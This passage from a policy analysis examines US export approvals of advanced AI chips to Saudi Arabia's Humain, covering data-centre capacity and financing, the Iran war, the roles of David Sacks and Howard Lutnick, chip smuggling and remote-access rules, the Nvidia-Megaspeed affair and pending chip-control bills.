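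Nvidia's figure of "several hundred thousand" GPUs in 500 MW was optimistic for the chips Humain is now ordering. The October figures of 84 MW for 27,000 GPUs imply about 3 kW per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, so a 500 MW site would hold roughly 160,000. The Middle East Institute's rule of thumb, 500,000 chips per gigawatt, implies 2 kW each and 250,000 chips in 500 MW. At these rates, the 600,000 chips would need between 1,200 and 1,900 MW, perhaps 50 times what Humain is likely to have running at the end of 2026.

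The approved 35,000 chips would use between 70 and 110 MW by the same arithmetic. The published limit probably did not constrain Humain in 2026, because 13,000 AMD chips and 6,000 B300s come to 19,000, well below it. The 21,000 Vera Rubin chips due in 2027 would bring the total to 40,000 even if Commerce counted each one as a single GB300, although each is considerably more powerful than a GB300. Unless the AMD chips or the American customer's chips have separate licences, Humain will probably need another approval by the middle of 2027.

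### Sites and money

The xAI data centre has made no visible progress. *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2025) noted that the partners did not reveal a location when they announced it, and there appear to have been no public reports since of a site, a building contract or a start of construction. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

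Gill (2025) reported in *Elon Musk Announces xAI, Humain, Nvidia Partnership To Launch 500MW Project* that the project would begin with a 50 MW stage. Humain has set aside the same amount for its unnamed American customer. That customer could be xAI, but the match is weak evidence because 50 MW is a common size for such deals.

Humain and DataVolt, the developer whose $20 billion plan for the United States was part of the May pledge, have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1,500 MW campus at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that this part is due in 2028. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of it, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

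Humain also agreed in August to build a 250 MW data centre with Together AI, an American cloud company. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* reports that the partners expect more than $5 billion in annualised revenue in the first year, which is very ambitious given how little capacity Humain has running.

Humain's financing is still small next to its plans. In November 2026 it signed loan agreements for up to $667 million with Infra, the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund. The loans follow a January framework for up to $1.2 billion and 250 MW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million is for GPUs, enough for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections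 that could serve up to 1,000 MW.

Building the grid early makes sense, because connections take a long time and later data centres can use them. But the split also shows how far the chips lag behind Saudi Arabia's plans. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $30 billion to $50 billion. At that price, Humain's target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 would cost $90 billion to $150 billion. Aramco's $2.6 billion and the Infra loans would together cover at most 4% of that. Customers and foreign partners may pay for much of the rest, but they have not publicly committed anything like that amount.

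### The war with Iran

The US-Israeli war with Iran began in February 2026. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed nearby and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). There appear to be no reports of damage to Humain's sites.

The effect on investment is harder to measure. About three months into the war, The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* found that companies were pausing or slowing some decisions. One developer, Pure Data Center Group, had paused investment decisions in the Middle East. The article also forecast higher costs for insurance, anti-drone equipment and stronger buildings. Amin responded that the kingdom's "scale is a strategic advantage", which does not answer the concern about safety.

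Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, is more optimistic. He argues that the Gulf still has capital, cheap energy and a good location for serving South Asia and East Africa, and says officials told him they would not slow down. He concedes that some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war ended. According to figures he cites, defenders had stopped about 95% of roughly 7,400 Iranian missiles and drones by 6 May.

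Those figures are less reassuring for data centres than he suggests. The remaining 5% caused about 400 impacts, and the damage in Bahrain shows that a drone can damage a data centre without hitting the building. But Humain's progress after March supports his view that the war did not stop the build-out. AMD's systems went live, work started at Oxagon, and Humain kept signing customers.

The war may still have delayed some projects. AMD's first large phase slipped from 2026 to 2027, and public updates on the xAI site have stopped, but the companies have not blamed the war for either. A worldwide shortage of chips and memory, AMD's own product schedule and slow export approvals could explain the delays just as well.

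### Saudi access compared with the UAE and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 received the same US approval in November 2025, but in July 2026 the UAE got a licence exemption that Saudi Arabia did not. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the UAE such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Freifeld links the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy towards Iran. Humain must still allow for a US licensing decision in its plans, in addition to the supply and power constraints that the exempt companies also face.

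Qatar still depends on US approval, but it has approval for far more chips than Saudi Arabia's Humain. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership" that allows the export of "tens of billions of dollars" of American semiconductors (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) puts the total for Qatar at 300,000 chips, more than eight times Humain's published approval. The comparison is rough because Commerce counted the Saudi chips in GB300 equivalents, and the Qatari chips may be of other types.

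Up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips are for data centres owned by American companies. This may have made the deal easier to approve, because Washington has more legal power over an American owner than over a Gulf state company. Saudi Arabia could seek a similar arrangement through Amazon, or through the customer for Humain's 50 MW.

xAI can now expand more easily in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia. It can send chips to its UAE operations without a licence, while filling its planned 500 MW site in Saudi Arabia would require approval for about 160,000 chips, more than four times the number the Commerce Department publicly approved for Humain.

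## The roles of David Sacks and Howard Lutnick, and the dispute over the deals

David Sacks argued publicly for selling chips to the Gulf, and Howard Lutnick ran the department that had to approve the sales. Their speeches and interviews make their aims fairly clear, but there is little evidence of what either man negotiated with the Saudis. Most of the evidence about their negotiations concerns the UAE.

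### Sacks's case for selling the chips

Sacks spoke at an investment forum in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department dropped the AI diffusion rule. Maccioni, Saba and colleagues of Reuters quote him as saying that the spread of American technology "is not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all". He said the United States had only ever meant to keep advanced chips from "countries of concern", not from friends and allies. He also thought people misunderstood how chips get diverted. He has argued that the chips sit in large, heavy server racks, so an inspector can visit a data centre and count them.

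Sacks made this argument more fully a week later in a television interview, reported in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He said that if Washington rejected the Gulf states, it would "drive them into the arms of China", and Huawei would build the region's AI infrastructure. He accused the Biden administration of alienating the Gulf states and denying them a part in AI.

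That accusation is overstated, because the Biden rule allowed a trusted Saudi company to buy large numbers of chips, though from an older and weaker generation than the GB300.

The warning about China is more serious, but it depends on China having enough good chips to sell abroad. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them inside China. If he was right, Huawei could not have filled the Gulf's orders in 2025. Sacks's argument is stronger over a longer period, because Huawei's output may grow and switching is expensive for a country that has built its data centres around one company's chips and software.

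### What Sacks negotiated, and when he left

There appears to be no public record of Sacks negotiating any specific term for Saudi Arabia, such as a number of chips or a security condition. He was in Riyadh and defended the deals afterwards. Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners* reports that he appeared on stage with the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, where he praised the kingdom's use of AI in gene therapy and described his visit to a start-up incubator. The article does not report what the two governments discussed in private.

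In the Fox Business interview he described two terms, "extensive security requirements" and a "matching requirement" under which the Gulf states must invest at least as much in the United States as at home. But he was talking about "these deals" in general, after a tour that also included the UAE and Qatar, and the interviewer did not ask which country had agreed to which terms.

Sacks had left his post as AI czar by 8 June 2026 (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On 4 October Trump gave the title to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who will also lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The UAE's licence exemption and Qatar's 300,000 chips came after Sacks left, so the policy of selling to the Gulf did not depend on him.

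Critics have also questioned Sacks's motives. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks has denied any conflict of interest, and the White House gave him ethics waivers that let him work on both subjects. The Gulf deals benefited American AI companies, but there appears to be no public evidence that he had a stake in Humain or made money from its purchases.

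### Lutnick and the link to investment

Lutnick had more direct power over the Saudi deals than Sacks, because BIS, which decides on Humain's licences, answers to him. Other departments have a say in export controls, but they cannot easily act without Commerce. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about this on television in November 2026. Bessent said four departments and offices had wanted to blacklist a company for months, "but Commerce has the pen".

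The evidence that Lutnick used this power to obtain investment concerns the UAE. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that he wanted the Emiratis to finalise investments in the United States before they could receive Nvidia's chips. This is press reporting, not a published condition, but it is consistent with the matching requirement Sacks described in May.

The evidence linking Saudi Arabia's chip approval to its investment pledge is only circumstantial. Commerce approved Humain's chips on 19 November 2025, the day after the crown prince raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion. Officials may well have connected the two. But the conditions Commerce mentioned concerned security and reporting, and the public Saudi documents do not appear to contain a matching requirement.

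Humain's 2030 target would cost $90 billion or more. If the matching requirement obliged the Saudis to invest as much in the United States, DataVolt's $20 billion plan would cover less than a quarter of that amount. Either the requirement did not apply to the kingdom in the form Sacks described, or nobody has enforced it yet.

*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, August 2026) found it unclear, even in the UAE's case, what the United States had received for relaxing its controls.

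### Smuggling and Chinese tenants

Members of Congress objected to the deals within days. On 15 May 2025, two days after Sacks spoke in Riyadh, the House select committee on China introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act. According to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, the bill would require Commerce to make exporters verify where advanced chips are, and would require chipmakers to report any diversion they learned about. A National Security Council spokesman replied that the administration could both lead the world in AI and keep its best technology from adversaries.

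Sacks's point about counting racks is a reasonable answer to one kind of smuggling, because a 2-tonne rack in a known building is hard to remove unnoticed and Humain has only a few sites. But it works only if somebody does the counting, and Humain's inspection terms are not public. Chips can also disappear before they reach a data centre. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

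On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that, to combat chip smuggling, it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement should apply to Humain, a non-American company that rents out computing power, although Nvidia did not name it. The trade site Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites a CSET estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to show that a chip has moved from Riyadh to Shenzhen, but not from one Riyadh warehouse to another.

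Counting and tracking chips doesn't prevent a Chinese company from using them remotely, because it can rent them through a subsidiary without any racks being moved. Sacks's argument in Riyadh therefore left out renting, which is probably easier for a Chinese AI company than smuggling.

The government's main answer came eighteen months later, in the remote-access rule of November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to check their customers, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. Both provisions matter for Saudi Arabia. The rule also introduces a licence requirement for five countries at higher risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand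 and Brazil), but Saudi Arabia is not among them.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Unless Humain's licence forbids it, a Chinese retailer could presumably still rent Saudi capacity for that purpose. BIS considers this use much less of a threat than training advanced models, which seems right, but a data-centre operator may find it hard to tell what a customer is running.

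Humain has reportedly assured Washington that it will not buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. It does not appear to have published the assurance in a form that outsiders could check, with a list of excluded companies or a penalty for breaking it. Such a promise would reduce the risk that Chinese equipment inside a data centre could let Beijing spy on it or learn about the American hardware. It would not stop Humain from renting to Chinese customers, and it would not cover the rest of the kingdom, where Huawei runs its own cloud service.

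### Computing power abroad and dependence on the Gulf

Another objection is that the deals move an important American industry overseas even if no chip reaches China. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios that Gulf subsidies could make it much cheaper to build there than in the United States. He compared this with flat screens, semiconductors and solar panels, which foreign governments had lured away with subsidies over decades. He also asked "how much control do you have?" if the servers are thousands of miles away in the desert.

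Sacks replied that the matching requirement would also pay for American data centres. He told Fox Business that he wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI". This reply is weak in Saudi Arabia's case because the evidence that the requirement applied there is weak.

A better answer is that the objection is stronger against the UAE, because the Saudi build-out is still small next to the 5-gigawatt campus the Emiratis are planning in Abu Dhabi. Goodrich himself expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the Middle East, and the biggest part of Humain's October 2026 plan is for an American customer. But the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain show that a data centre's location matters even when its owner is American.

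The last objection is about how the Saudi government might use the chips. CFR warned that authoritarian governments could use them for "malign purposes", though it did not give a Saudi example. But the crown prince chairs Humain, and a government with a large supply of computing power can monitor its citizens more cheaply. The administration's public arguments do not address this concern. Sacks's case was about China, and a promise to keep the chips out of China does not restrict how the Saudi government uses them.

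Washington also risks becoming dependent on the kingdom. Goodrich said the Gulf states "are always going to be hedging their bets", keeping their economic and security ties with both powers. For now the United States has the stronger position, because Humain needs American chips for every expansion and Washington can refuse the next licence. That advantage would shrink if American AI companies came to rely on Saudi data centres, since cutting off Humain would then hurt its American customers too. CFR left open whether selling the technology would bind its foreign users to the United States.

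### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026 these arguments became part of a much larger scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of helping China obtain advanced American AI chips. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for Beijing. He disputes that she is a Chinese agent. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

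Lutnick came under pressure because Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to sensitive American technology. Bessent said the Treasury, the State Department, the War Department and the US Trade Representative had all supported blacklisting the company. Mollman relays reports that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it at the White House, which a Commerce spokesperson denied.

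The complaint concerned more than one company. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on blacklisting the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks. On 12 November, citing two unnamed people, it reported in *White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick's ouster amid Nvidia export concerns* (2026) that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. Earlier that day, a White House official had said that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

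Trump kept Lutnick, saying on 16 November that he did not plan to replace him and that he had "done a very good job", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026). Lutnick may still have lost authority. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text of the remote-access rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce. Either Lutnick had lost control of the subject for a time, or Commerce wanted it known that others had written the rule.

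Lutnick was still in office in early December, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) said he would testify voluntarily before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. He can expect hard questions there. Huang told congressional investigators that Trump and Lutnick were his main contacts in the administration, according to AFP's *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China, details affair with woman* (2026). Raw Story, a partisan site relaying CNN, says in *Trump's 'most disliked' Cabinet secretary in danger of losing last key ally* (2026) that Lutnick has alienated lawmakers in both parties.

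None of the reporting on Megaspeed accuses Humain or the Saudi government of anything. The affair matters to the kingdom because Humain will probably need another licence by mid-2027, and the official who grants it will have to defend the decision to a suspicious Congress. Before Huang returned, Soliman told Hancock that the deals with Humain and G42 rested on agreements between governments and would survive Huang's departure, though they would lose their main promoter. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to check more carefully how its Gulf customers used the chips. The affair did not stop Washington from approving exports to the region. Commerce announced Qatar's much larger deal the day Huang returned.

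### The chip-control bills

The scandal also helped three bills that were already moving. By July 2026 their supporters were trying to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last lawmaker whose approval was needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, describes what each bill would do. None was law by 5 December.

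| Bill | Main provisions | Effect on Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Makes Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Direct: it would cover Humain's chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; targets remote use by Chinese AI companies; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced-chip sales | Would limit Humain's choice of customers; might expose its licences to a vote in Congress |
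| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment | None that is obvious, since the kingdom buys finished chips |

The 30-day window could matter most to Humain, but it is unclear whether it would apply to exports to a partner such as Saudi Arabia. If it did, opponents of the Gulf deals would gain a formal chance to stop a Saudi licence. They have little direct power now because the executive branch controls licensing.

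If the Chip Security Act passed in the form that a House committee approved in March 2026, it would apply to Saudi Arabia, because that version covers chips exported to any foreign country. The text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism for those chips. Commerce could choose from several, including location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that a data centre could hide its violations before an audit it knew was coming, and says inspections should be random. Her reading of the text is sound on this point. Sacks's proposal to send someone to count the racks has the same weakness if the operator knows when the inspector will arrive.
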